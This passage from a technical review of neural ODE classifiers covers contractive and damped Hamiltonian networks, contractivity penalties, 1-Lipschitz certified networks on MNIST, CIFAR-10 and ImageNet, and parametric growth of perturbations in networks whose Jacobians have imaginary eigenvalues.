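This rules out exploding gradients. It also gives L ≤ e^(−ρT/2), because the proof covers any two starting states. Suppose, for example, that the curvature lies between 1 and 4 and J is standard. Then β = 2.5 and α = 0.6, and ε = 0.04 requires γ ≥ 0.82. With γ = 0.82, ρ is 0.204, and a flow of length T = 10 has L ≤ 0.36.

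Zakwan and colleagues conclude from L < 1 that the network is robust, but a certified radius also depends on the winning class's margin over the runner-up, and contraction can shrink that margin along with the perturbation. They concede that all trajectories of a contracting network converge to a single one, which may limit its flexibility, and argue that some loss of flexibility seems unavoidable in making a network more robust.

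The theorem measures distances in the Euclidean norm. Damped oscillations contract less easily in the largest-component norm, which suits attacks that change every pixel by a limited amount. Kuang and Lin prove that a 2×2 system with distinct eigenvalues can avoid expansion in some weighted version of that norm only if the real parts of the eigenvalues are negative and at least as large in magnitude as the imaginary parts. With the standard J, the matrix J − γI has eigenvalues −γ ± i, so γ must be at least 1. In the Euclidean norm, any positive γ is enough.

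### Updating γ during training

Training changes K and W, which changes c₁, c₂ and the smallest admissible γ. Zakwan and colleagues therefore repeat three steps. They compute the loss on the training data with the current γ, update the weights by backpropagation, then recompute c₁ and c₂ and adjust γ and ε to satisfy the condition again. This requires no constraint on the weights and no penalty term in the loss. The network contracts if training stops after the third step of any round.

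The procedure does not train γ. Each adjustment changes the network after the weights have been updated to reduce the loss, so it can undo part of that progress. Zakwan and colleagues have not proved that the iteration converges, but they report that it always did in their experiments. The size of γ and its drawbacks depend mainly on κ, because a small κ brings α close to 1.

They checked the gradient bound on a dataset of two concentric circles, using 16 layers with κ = 0.04 and ε = 10⁻⁹. The norms of the sensitivity matrices stayed between 0.32 and 1 throughout training, and test accuracy reached 99.12%. With such a small ε and a total time of only 0.01, the theorem guarantees little more than that gaps do not grow. A rate high enough to shrink gaps strongly would also make gradients vanish.

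### Tests with noise

The first robustness experiment used six points in the plane, three from each of two classes. Zakwan and colleagues trained an ordinary neural ODE and a contractive one to separate the classes, then looked for the largest disc around the training points within which each network made no mistakes. The radius was 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.7 for the contractive one. They did not derive these radii from the bound on Φ. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of damping, because they did not test an undamped Hamiltonian network.

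The second experiment, on MNIST, does include an undamped Hamiltonian network. Every network has a convolutional input layer, followed by 4, 8 or 12 layers of the type being tested and a linear read-out. The Hamiltonian networks use forward Euler with h = 0.1 and the standard J, and the contractive network has W = 0 and κ = 0.0004. Training uses only clean images. The test images have either Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.05 or 0.2, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns 5% or 20% of the pixels black or white.

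| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, 0.05 | Gaussian, 0.2 | Salt and pepper, 5% | Salt and pepper, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 97.01% | 63.00% | 52.56% | 59.80% | 42.02% |
| 4 | Hamiltonian, undamped | 94.60% | 31.12% | 26.65% | 30.52% | 23.83% |
| 4 | Hamiltonian, contractive | 92.38% | 81.30% | 77.69% | 79.86% | 63.84% |
| 8 | Residual | 97.28% | 32.99% | 30.56% | 30.27% | 28.11% |
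| 8 | Hamiltonian, undamped | 95.17% | 60.80% | 49.88% | 61.15% | 45.62% |
| 8 | Hamiltonian, contractive | 89.01% | 86.33% | 81.85% | 84.22% | 72.18% |
| 12 | Residual | 96.86% | 39.13% | 34.04% | 41.04% | 29.80% |
| 12 | Hamiltonian, undamped | 95.23% | 26.79% | 23.53% | 27.48% | 22.75% |
| 12 | Hamiltonian, contractive | 89.76% | 85.68% | 80.97% | 84.88% | 72.82% |

With 12 layers and the weaker Gaussian noise, the contractive network lost about 4 points of accuracy and the undamped one lost 68. This is direct evidence that a Hamiltonian structure without damping does not protect against noise. But the size of the contractive network's advantage is uncertain. As the number of layers increased, the undamped network's accuracy under this noise went from 31% to 61% to 27%, and the residual network's from 63% to 33% to 39%. These jumps suggest the result depends heavily on the individual training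 run. The table's averages cover ten noisy copies of the test set, and Zakwan and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs.

Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points compared with the undamped network. In the 2021 experiments by Galimberti and colleagues, a network with only the convolution and the read-out reached 92.64% on clean MNIST images, more than the contractive networks with 8 and 12 layers. The training set-ups evidently differed, since the eight-layer undamped network scored 98.38% in 2021 and only 95.17% here. Still, including a network with no Hamiltonian layers in the noise tests would better isolate the effect of contraction, because such a network may also withstand noise well.

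All these tests use random noise. An adversary chooses the most harmful perturbation, and Zakwan and colleagues left adversarial attacks to future work. Nor did they compute a certified radius for any MNIST image. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) carries out this calculation for networks built from D contractive convolutional blocks. If each block multiplies the largest component of a gap by at most λ < 1 and the layers before them by at most L_front, then a change of up to ε in every pixel alters the score of the predicted class by at most

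‖w‖₁ L_front λ^D ε,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute read-out weights. The other scores are constant in this construction, so the prediction is certain to stand if its lead is larger than that. For the MNIST networks of 2022, a comparable calculation would have to include the convolutional input layer, whose amplification the theorem does not limit. It would also need a proof that the Euler layers contract, and Zakwan and colleagues name discretizations that preserve contraction as an open task.

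### A penalty for convolutional networks

The Hamiltonian construction does not carry over easily to other neural ODEs, including convolutional ones. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) therefore add a term to the training loss that penalizes violations of a contraction condition. They chose contraction over asymptotic stability because trajectories that eventually converge can still become arbitrarily far apart at a finite time, which is when a classifier's output is taken.

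Their condition is that Jac + Jacᵀ + ρI has only negative eigenvalues at every state, which means that the logarithmic norm stays below −ρ/2. The most general version of the penalty checks this at the states that the training data visit. It is costly, because it needs the Jacobian at each of them, and it promotes contraction only near those states. For the equation dy/dt = σ(Wy + b), a cheaper version needs only the weights. If the slopes of σ lie between two positive numbers s₁ and s₂, the network contracts when

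2s₁|W_ii| > ρ + s₂ Σ (|W_ij| + |W_ji|), with the sum over j ≠ i,

for every i and every diagonal entry W_ii is negative. The proof uses Gershgorin's theorem, by which a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The diagonal entries of W pull each component back, and the condition makes this pull stronger than the coupling between components. In a convolution the diagonal entries of W are the central entries of the filters, and the sums of the absolute filter entries bound the coupling. The penalty therefore needs only the filters and never the huge matrix W.

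The experiments compare the same convolutional neural ODE with and without the penalty, over ten training runs each, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The attacks are PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The table lists mean accuracies, along with the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and the largest change allowed per pixel in the attacks.

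| Test | MNIST, plain | MNIST, with penalty | Fashion-MNIST, plain | Fashion-MNIST, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98% | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Gaussian, 0.1 | 65% | 94% | 75% | 85% |
| Gaussian, 0.2 | 45% | 79% | 47% | 72% |
| Salt and pepper, 30% | 42% | 48% | 38% | 42% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 42% | 68% | 13% | 28% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 91% | 95% | 62% | 71% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 36% | 66% | 11% | 26% |

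Unlike the 2022 construction, the penalty did not reduce clean accuracy, and it helped against attacks as well as noise. Larger filters gave similar results. On MNIST under the weakest Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 23 points for the plain network and 4 points with the penalty. The plain network's variation confirms that single runs, such as those the 2022 table appears to contain, are a poor guide.

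To test for gradient masking, Zakwan and colleagues computed attacks on the plain network and applied the altered images to the penalized one. The penalized network's accuracy under PGD at 0.03 was 89.3% on these images, compared with 64.9% when they attacked it directly. This is some evidence against masking, because misleading gradients would have weakened the direct attack. The fixed-step Euler solver also rules out the masking that Huang and colleagues found with adaptive solvers. But the comparison is a weak test, because images altered to fool one network often fail to fool another. It does not replace gradient-free attacks or a loss based on the gap between class scores, the two tests that revealed gradient masking in SONet.

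The penalized networks have no certificate either. The penalty discourages violations of the condition but does not rule them out, and the paper does not report whether the trained weights satisfy it. Even if they do, the guarantee is weak. With the chosen values ρ = 2 and T = 0.1, the condition ensures only that L is at most e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Robustness also hardly changed when Zakwan and colleagues varied ρ from 0.1 to 15. At ρ = 0.1 the condition requires little more than that distances do not grow, which is all that non-expansive designs require. Zakwan and colleagues describe a way to enforce their condition exactly, by computing each diagonal entry of W from the other entries in its row and column, but their experiments use the penalty.

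### Stable port-Hamiltonian networks

Other damped Hamiltonian networks guarantee convergence to an equilibrium instead of contraction. Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, developed one for learning the motion of physical systems from measurements. It has the form (J − R)∇H plus external inputs, and J and R may depend on the state. H comes from an input-convex network f, whose weights and activation functions ensure that its output is a convex function of its input:

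H(y) = f(y) − f(y₀) − ∇f(y₀)·(y − y₀) + ε‖y − y₀‖².

Subtracting the tangent plane at y₀ puts the minimum there, and the last term makes that minimum strict. Roth and colleagues prove that, without external inputs, all trajectories stay bounded and y₀ is Lyapunov stable. If R has only positive eigenvalues, every trajectory converges to y₀.

This guarantee holds for any amount of damping, whereas contraction in the 2022 theorem requires γ to exceed a threshold. But the guarantee is weaker than contraction, because it does not limit how far two trajectories can separate before they converge. For example, with H = (p² + 100q²)/2, the standard J and very light damping, a state that starts 1 away from the equilibrium in the q direction is almost 10 away after a quarter of an oscillation, and only then slowly comes closer. *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (2024) proves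 a stronger result for a related design, in which the distance to the equilibrium falls exponentially up to a fixed overshoot factor. However, this factor also applies only to the distance between a trajectory and the equilibrium, not between two arbitrary trajectories.

Roth and colleagues use the guarantee to prevent absurd predictions outside the training data. They trained 20 copies of each model on measurements from two connected water tanks and then simulated switching off the pump. When the equilibrium was fixed at the empty state, all copies of the stable network predicted that the tanks would drain. The unconstrained neural ODEs and port-Hamiltonian networks predicted a range of final levels, and some predicted that the levels would keep oscillating. On a simulated 3D-printing process with a 40-dimensional state, the stable network's average temperature error peaked below 30 kelvin,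 while the other models' errors grew rapidly.

The convex energy limits this network to systems with one equilibrium. Heilig and colleagues fitted it to the damped double well, and it learned only one valley. Its error in predicting the velocity was 0.088, about 23 times that of an unconstrained neural ODE. Their alternative, which multiplies several convex energies that are each zero at a different equilibrium, reduced the error to 0.0009. On a pendulum above four magnets, however, the unconstrained network remained more accurate. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, also give up convexity so that their model can preserve several stable equilibria. Both designs suit physical systems that can come to rest in more than one place, but neither can contract, because trajectories that settle at different equilibria do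 not converge to each other.

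## The view that perturbations need only not grow

Contraction pushes L below 1, but the formula for the certified radius requires only a known bound on L. Researchers who build 1-Lipschitz networks therefore require only that the distance between two states never increase, which gives L ≤ 1 from the input image to the class scores.

### Why a smaller L need not help

Shrinking all features by the same factor, as dy/dt = −y does, leaves the certified radius unchanged. In the earlier example with a radius of 2, halving the final features and the biases of the read-out lowers L from 1 to 0.5 and the lead from 3 to 1.5, but the radius stays at 2 because every input keeps its class. Dividing all scores by a known L likewise makes any network 1-Lipschitz without changing a prediction or a radius, so the value 1 is a choice of units.

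A large lead is also meaningless by itself. Brau and colleagues measured the lead of two classifiers along a line from a CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary. In an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the lead fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

Scale does matter during training. The usual loss converts scores into probabilities, and a lead of 0.34 over a single rival gives the winning class a probability of only 58%. The loss therefore stays high even when the prediction is safely certified. Many researchers divide the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the loss. *LiST* (2026) points out that this implicitly changes the Lipschitz constant. A temperature of 0.1, for example, makes the scores ten times as steep. Researchers also commonly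 subtract an offset from the correct class's score, so that training continues until the lead exceeds a target. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Linear antisymmetric flows

The simplest network with L = 1 is the flow

dy/dt = A(t)y, with A(t) antisymmetric for every t.

As with constant weights, the gap δ between two solutions keeps its length because δᵀAδ = 0 at every time t. The flow map is therefore an isometry, however fast A changes. With a linear read-out, the certified radius r is then the smallest value of (z_k − z_i) / ‖w_k − w_i‖ over all rival classes i.

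This flow conserves the energy ½‖y‖², so it is a conservative network with a certificate. All singular values of its sensitivity matrix Φ are 1, so gradients neither vanish nor explode. The certificate is also exact. The lead over class i is a linear function of y(0), and its gradient, Φᵀ(w_k − w_i), has the same length as w_k − w_i, so moving y(0) a distance r against the gradient for the closest rival reaches the decision boundary.

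However, a rotation followed by a linear read-out is only a linear classifier. Making the flow nonlinear breaks the isometry, because *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) shows that a field whose Jacobian is antisymmetric at every state must be linear. A nonlinear network with L ≤ 1 must therefore shrink some gaps or apply its nonlinearity between the rotations.

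### Convex potentials

Meunier and colleagues let gaps shrink by adding the downhill slope of a convex function g to the rotation:

dy/dt = −∇g(y) + Ay.

The Jacobian is −∇²g + A. Its symmetric part is −∇²g because A is antisymmetric. Since g is convex, ∇²g has no negative eigenvalues, so the logarithmic norm μ is at most zero at every state and L ≤ 1. These bounds still hold if the two terms change with t. If no eigenvalue of ∇²g exceeds c, the distance between two trajectories at time T is at least e^(−cT) times its initial value, which limits how far gradients can vanish.

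Unlike the contractive Hamiltonian network, the equation of Meunier and colleagues needs no minimum amount of damping. The network's Jacobian is (J − γI)S, where S is the Hessian of the energy. The symmetric part of JS, (JS − SJ)/2, is usually not zero and can widen the gap between trajectories. In Meunier and colleagues' equation, A multiplies the state itself and cannot widen the gap.

Non-expansion also allows more than one equilibrium, whereas contraction does not, which is why Ehrhardt and colleagues call contraction restrictive. For example, with A = 0 and g = ½y₁² in the plane, y₁ decays while y₂ stays constant, and every point with y₁ = 0 is an equilibrium. Such a flow can suppress a feature irrelevant to the class while preserving the distances that separate the classes.

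For g, Meunier and colleagues use the same kind of function that serves as the energy in the Hamiltonian networks, with gradient Kᵀσ(Ky + b) and Hessian KᵀDK. If the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues λ of the Hessian lie between 0 and ‖K‖². An Euler step of size h multiplies a gap along an eigenvector by 1 − hλ. This factor stays between −1 and 1 if

0 ≤ h ≤ 2/‖K‖².

With the largest permitted step, the layer is

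y_{j+1} = y_j − (2/‖K‖²) Kᵀσ(Ky_j + b).

Meunier and colleagues call this the convex potential layer. Apart from the step size, it is the forward Euler layer of a Hamiltonian network with −I in place of J. This change provides the upper bound on L, but the energy is no longer conserved.

Such a long step no longer follows the differential equation closely. For example, let K have a single row, the unit vector w, with ReLU activation and no bias. The exact flow moves a state with w·y > 0 towards the plane w·y = 0 but never across it. The layer reflects that state across the plane and leaves states with w·y ≤ 0 unchanged.

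The rotation needs a different solver because forward Euler lengthens gaps. Meunier and colleagues therefore split each step in two and treat A separately. The midpoint method gives the Cayley transform, (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2), and the exact solution gives the matrix exponential of A. Both matrices are orthogonal. Implicit Euler shortens gaps, but Meunier and colleagues reject it on the grounds that it lengthens them. It would keep L ≤ 1 but weaken the gradients. Their experiments use only the convex potential layer, without a rotation.

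A network can also expand gaps if it shrinks them afterwards. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) combines a flow that expands at a rate of at most a for time t₁ with one that contracts at a rate of at least c for time t₂. The pair has L ≤ 1 if at₁ ≤ ct₂. For instance, contraction at rate 1 for one unit of time offsets expansion at rate 2 for half a unit.

### Orthogonal convolutions and folding

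Image classifiers need the rotation in the form of a convolution. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, start from an arbitrary filter M and subtract a copy of it that they flip horizontally and vertically, with input and output channels exchanged. The flipped filter has the transposed Jacobian, so the difference has an antisymmetric Jacobian A. They prove that every convolution filter with an antisymmetric Jacobian arises in this way. The layer then applies

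e^A y = y + Ay + A²y/2! + A³y/3! + …

by repeating the convolution. This is the solution of dy/dt = Ay after one unit of time, so the layer is an antisymmetric flow and an isometry.

A computer can sum only finitely many terms of the series for e^A. Singla and Feizi prove that, when A is antisymmetric, the sum of the first k terms differs from e^A by at most ‖A‖^k/k!. They scale the filters so that ‖A‖ is at most 2.1, and use 6 terms in training and 12 in evaluation. With 12 terms the error is at most 0.000015, so 40 layers could raise L to at most about 1.0006.

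Singla and Feizi concede that the repeated convolutions make evaluation slow. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) shortens training by computing the weight gradient with a single convolution. *Orthogonium* (2026) computes the exponential of the filter once and reuses it for all images. But the resulting filter is larger, and convolution software works best with small filters, so the practical gain is limited.

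The nonlinearity comes from MaxMin, an activation function that sorts the features in pairs, replacing (a, b) by (max(a, b), min(a, b)). This folds the plane along the diagonal a = b. Two points on the same side of the diagonal stay the same distance apart. If they lie on opposite sides, folding turns the straight line between them into a bent path of the same length, so they cannot end up farther apart. MaxMin therefore has L = 1. Unlike ReLU, it also preserves the length of gradients, because for any input it only reorders the features.

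Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, show that sorting a pair of numbers (a, b) is the same as taking an absolute value in rotated coordinates. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second and rotating back gives the sorted pair. No neural ODE can do this on its own state space, because its flow map is invertible, while sorting sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point.

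### Certified accuracy

All figures below are for CIFAR-10. The radii are Euclidean distances over the whole image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first two rows, from Meunier and colleagues, show the state of the field in 2021, and the others come from Hu and colleagues. BRONet is a 2025 network with orthogonal layers built from reflections. "Extra images" means the training data included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

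| Network | Extra images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew orthogonal, 20 layers (2021) | no | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Convex potential, largest version (2021) | no | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
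| Skew orthogonal, recent training | yes | 86.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 54.1% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The certified figures are proven lower bounds, unlike the attack results for SONet and HANG, but the radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over all of them alters each by about two thirds of one of the 255 brightness steps, and a change of length 108/255 alters each by about two steps. The attacks on SONet could change every number by about eight steps.

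The choice of layer has mattered less than the training. With larger networks, newer losses and extra images, skew orthogonal convolutions rose from 62.7% to 78.2% at the smallest radius and came within half a point of BRONet at most radii. In the same comparison, seven ways of enforcing the Lipschitz bound all scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at the smallest radius.

LipNeXt still relies on antisymmetric matrices. Its training multiplies each orthogonal weight matrix by the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix, so the weights stay orthogonal after every update, apart from small errors. Instead of using convolutions, it shifts some features by one pixel, which only rearranges them. This reduced computation enough to train networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy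 at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a second network of that size for a radius of 1, and it reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and extra images, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

A certificate can understate robustness when the layers shrink the differences between inputs. In 2021, Meunier and colleagues' smallest convex potential network was over 10 percentage points more accurate than a ten-layer skew orthogonal network under a PGD attack of length 0.8, although their certified accuracies were similar. They suggest this is because their network's actual Lipschitz constant is below the bound of 1, while orthogonal layers meet the bound exactly.

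### What 1-Lipschitz networks can fit

For two classes, the limit L ≤ 1 does not rule out any decision boundary. The signed distance from an input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is 1-Lipschitz. A network that computed it would have exactly that decision boundary, and the absolute value of its score would be the largest radius that any certificate could give. The limit only restricts how large the score can be near the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to approximate the signed distance.

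A particular architecture may still be unable to represent every 1-Lipschitz function. One example is |x|, which has a single kink. A ReLU network can compute it as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), but if neither weight matrix may have a norm above 1, each must be divided by √2, and the output is only |x|/2. According to Brau and colleagues, no stack of layers with this norm limit can represent |x| exactly. A convex potential layer with K = −1 and no bias can, because it computes x + 2max(−x, 0) = |x|.

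Meunier and colleagues conceded in 2021 that their networks may not express all 1-Lipschitz functions, and that the question is difficult even for linear ones. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) partly answered it by proving that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes normally has. The corresponding theorem for networks that sort holds when distances are measured by the largest component, but does not carry over directly to the Euclidean distances used in the certificates.

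In practice these networks fit less well than the theory allows. Singla and Feizi reported 95.1% clean accuracy for an ordinary 18-layer residual network, but 76.4% for their 20-layer certified network and 71.6% for the 40-layer version. Hu and colleagues say that earlier 1-Lipschitz models underfit even small datasets, and their own gains come more from width than from depth. On 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy stayed at about 27% when the number of layers rose from 64 to 128.

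They also found that larger networks overfit. Without extra training images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Synthetic images reduce overfitting, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. They also note that nobody has certified a transformer, the architecture behind language models, at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

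The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Power iteration, the usual method of computing ‖K‖, approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is 1% too low, the step of a convex potential layer is 2% too long, and the layer can lengthen a gap by 4%. Over 120 layers, the depth of the largest convolutional part in 2021, that could multiply a gap by more than 100. To avoid this, Meunier and colleagues ran 100 iterations per layer before certifying. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of another certifier's code found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. LipNeXt saves time with low-precision arithmetic, so its certificates also depend on rounding errors throughout the computation.

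## Whether imaginary eigenvalues limit the growth of a perturbation

Non-expansive networks have a Lipschitz constant L ≤ 1 because the symmetric part of their Jacobian has no positive eigenvalue. Antisymmetric and Hamiltonian networks satisfy a condition on the Jacobian itself, whose eigenvalues are all imaginary. A linear flow dy/dt = Ay with antisymmetric A meets both conditions. If an activation function is applied between A and the velocity, the Jacobian's eigenvalues can all be imaginary even though its symmetric part has a positive eigenvalue.

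### Growth at a single moment

The Jacobian of dy/dt = σ(Ay + b) is DA, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes d₁, …, d_n. Since Aᵀ = −A, its symmetric part is (DA − AD)/2, with entries

½(d_i − d_j)a_ij.

The diagonal entries of the symmetric part are zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, and a small gap in the corresponding direction is growing. They are all zero only at states where every two components coupled by A have the same slope.

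Consider the system dy₁/dt = −tanh y₂, dy₂/dt = tanh y₁ at the state (0, 2). The slope of tanh is 0.07 at 2 and 1 at 0, so the Jacobian has rows (0, −0.07) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues of about ±0.27i. Its symmetric part has off-diagonal entries of 0.46, so the logarithmic norm μ is also 0.46. At that moment, a perturbation in the direction (1, 1) grows at a rate of 0.46, and one in the direction (1, −1) shrinks at the same rate.

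Antisymmetry does limit the growth rate μ. Subtracting ½I from D leaves DA − AD unchanged, and D − ½I has norm at most ½ when the slopes lie between 0 and 1. Therefore μ ≤ ‖A‖/2 at every state and L ≤ e^(‖A‖T/2), the square root of Grönwall's bound. For ‖A‖ = 2 and T = 10, this still allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of about 22,000. With ReLU, the slopes are 0 or 1, and μ is half the norm of the block of A that connects active components to inactive ones.

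A positive μ does not by itself cause lasting growth. An oscillator with dp/dt = −4q and dq/dt = p has μ = 1.5 at all times, but it never stretches a gap by more than a factor of 2, because the gap keeps rotating from growing directions into shrinking ones. Growth accumulates only if the network changes before the gap turns too far.

### Marginally stable layers that compound

A linear system is marginally stable if its solutions neither diverge nor decay to zero. A mass on a spring with energy ½(p² + ω²q²) follows dp/dt = −ω²q and dq/dt = p. Its eigenvalues are ±iω, and it is marginally stable for every frequency ω. After a quarter of a period, a time of π/(2ω), the state (p, q) becomes (−ωq, p/ω).

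Run it for a quarter period at ω = 2 and then for a quarter period at ω = 1:

(p, q) → (−2q, p/2) → (−p/2, −2q).

The pair of blocks doubles q, halves p and reverses both signs. Ten such pairs take 23.6 units of time and stretch a perturbation along q by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, although every Jacobian has imaginary eigenvalues. Neither block alone can stretch a perturbation by more than a factor of 2, however long it runs, and the block with ω = 1 is an isometry.

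The growth comes from the timing of the changes in stiffness, as when a child pumps a swing. The stiffness ω² rises from 1 to 4 when the spring is fully stretched, which multiplies the energy by four. It falls back to 1 when the mass passes through q = 0, where the spring stores no energy, so the drop in stiffness leaves the energy unchanged.

As a Hamiltonian network, the example reads

dy/dt = J Kᵀ tanh(Ky),

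with the standard J and with K alternating between diag(1, 2) and the identity matrix. The origin is an equilibrium at which all slopes of tanh are 1, so the sensitivity matrix for that starting state is exactly the product of the linear blocks. The flow map therefore has L ≥ 1,024. J is the same at every depth, so the network satisfies the theorem that rules out vanishing gradients.

A perturbation of finite size stops growing when it leaves the region in which tanh is nearly linear. In a numerical solution, a state that starts at p = 0, q = 0.5 is about 0.95 from the origin after one pair of blocks, 1.25 after two and 1.0 after three. A perturbation of 0.001 grows more than 900-fold in ten pairs, whereas one of 0.1 can grow only about tenfold. Dividing the weights K by 10 makes the distance at which growth stops ten times larger, but the same growth then takes 100 times as long.

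In a recurrent network, the inputs can produce this growth while the weights stay fixed. Chang and colleagues argue that inputs and biases have an insignificant effect on stability, since they enter the Jacobian only through the bounded matrix D. A version of their network with two components and no damping is a counterexample. Let A have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and let the inputs hold the argument of the first tanh at 0, where the slope is 1, and that of the second at 1.317, where the slope is ¼. The eigenvalues are then ±i/2, so a quarter period lasts π. If the inputs swap the two arguments after one quarter period and hold them there for another, the eigenvalues stay the same, but a small gap along y₂ ends up four times as long. Ten repetitions amplify the gap about a million times.

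### The reply that weights vary slowly

Haber and Ruthotto anticipated part of this problem, because their stability condition requires the change in the weights to be "sufficiently slow". The stability proposition in *Information propagation dynamics in Deep Graph Networks* (2024) similarly assumes that the Jacobian "does not change significantly over time", but neither condition sets a numerical limit on the change.

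In a damped system, where the eigenvalues of a bounded Jacobian all have real parts of at most −α for some α > 0, perturbations still decay if the Jacobian changes more slowly than some threshold rate. That threshold shrinks to zero as α does, so the result provides no such threshold for systems with imaginary eigenvalues.

Suppose the spring's stiffness is 1 + ε cos 2t. Its rate of change is at most 2ε, which can be as small as desired, and the eigenvalues stay imaginary. But the stiffness rises and falls twice per oscillation, in step with the motion, and for small ε a perturbation grows roughly like e^(εt/4). This effect is called parametric resonance. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation grows about twelvefold by t = 100. Halving ε only doubles the time needed for the same growth.

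The smoothness penalty in the training loss does not prevent such growth either. It squares each change in K, so many small changes add less to the penalty than a few large ones. If the spring alternates between frequencies 1.1 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, each pair of blocks stretches q by a factor of 1.1, and 73 pairs stretch it by a factor of about 1,050. This takes nine times as long as the original example, but the penalty is thirteen times smaller. In a deep enough network, a given amplification can therefore occur with almost no penalty.

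Both Haber and Ruthotto and Chang and colleagues mention that a more accurate criterion uses kinematic eigenvalues. The idea is to describe the gap δ in coordinates that move with it. Write δ = Q(t)w, with an invertible matrix Q(t) chosen so that the components of w evolve independently. Then

dw/dt = Λ(t)w, with Λ = Q⁻¹ Jac Q − Q⁻¹ dQ/dt,

where Λ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the kinematic eigenvalues. If Q and its inverse stay bounded, the integrals of their real parts determine the long-term growth. Ordinary eigenvalues leave out the term with dQ/dt, which accounts for the turning of the coordinates. In the alternating oscillator, the ordinary eigenvalues are ±2i and ±i, while the kinematic ones have average real parts of ±0.29, which is log 2 divided by the duration of a pair.

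That figure came from multiplying the two quarter-period matrices, which requires solving the equation first. Finding the kinematic eigenvalues generally requires this too. Galimberti and colleagues point out that the transformation Q depends on the sensitivity matrix, so finding these eigenvalues is as hard as computing that matrix. They also know of no direct link between how fast the Jacobian varies and whether the sensitivity matrix stays bounded. In their example, the weights are constant and the state can be made to move as slowly as desired, yet the gradients explode because neighbouring orbits drift out of phase.

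### The criticism in *RNNs of RNNs*

Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, reached the same conclusion using contraction theory. They attribute to Haber and Ruthotto and to Chang and colleagues the claim that a nonlinear system is stable if its Jacobian's eigenvalues have strictly negative real parts, and call it "generally false". This goes further than the examples above, because it means that even strictly negative real parts don't guarantee stability. The criticism applies fully to Chang and colleagues' proposition, which doesn't limit how fast the Jacobian can change, but less so to Haber and Ruthotto's version, which includes a vague limit.

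The paper also shows what a usable condition on speed looks like. It studies recurrent networks of the form

dx/dt = −x + Wφ(x) + u(t),

where φ is the activation function, u the input and −x a leak that pulls every component towards zero. With antisymmetric W, a gap follows dδ/dt = (−I + WD)δ. Measure its squared length with the slopes as weights, as δᵀDδ. Since DWD is antisymmetric, it drops out:

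d(δᵀDδ)/dt = δᵀ(dD/dt − 2D)δ.

The weighted length shrinks as long as no slope increases at a relative rate of 2 or more per unit of time. Kozachkov and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers weight matrices with a symmetric part. The 2 comes entirely from the leak. Without the leak, the term −2D disappears, and the condition fails as soon as any slope rises. An undamped network cannot meet such a condition for long, because its slopes rise and fall as the state moves.

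Even with the leak, the weighted length is an imperfect substitute for Euclidean distance. A component whose slope is 0.07 adds little to the weighted length, so the Euclidean gap can still grow by a factor of up to 1/√0.07, or about 3.8, when the difference becomes concentrated in such a component. A certificate would need a lower bound on the slopes at time T as well as a limit on how fast they change.

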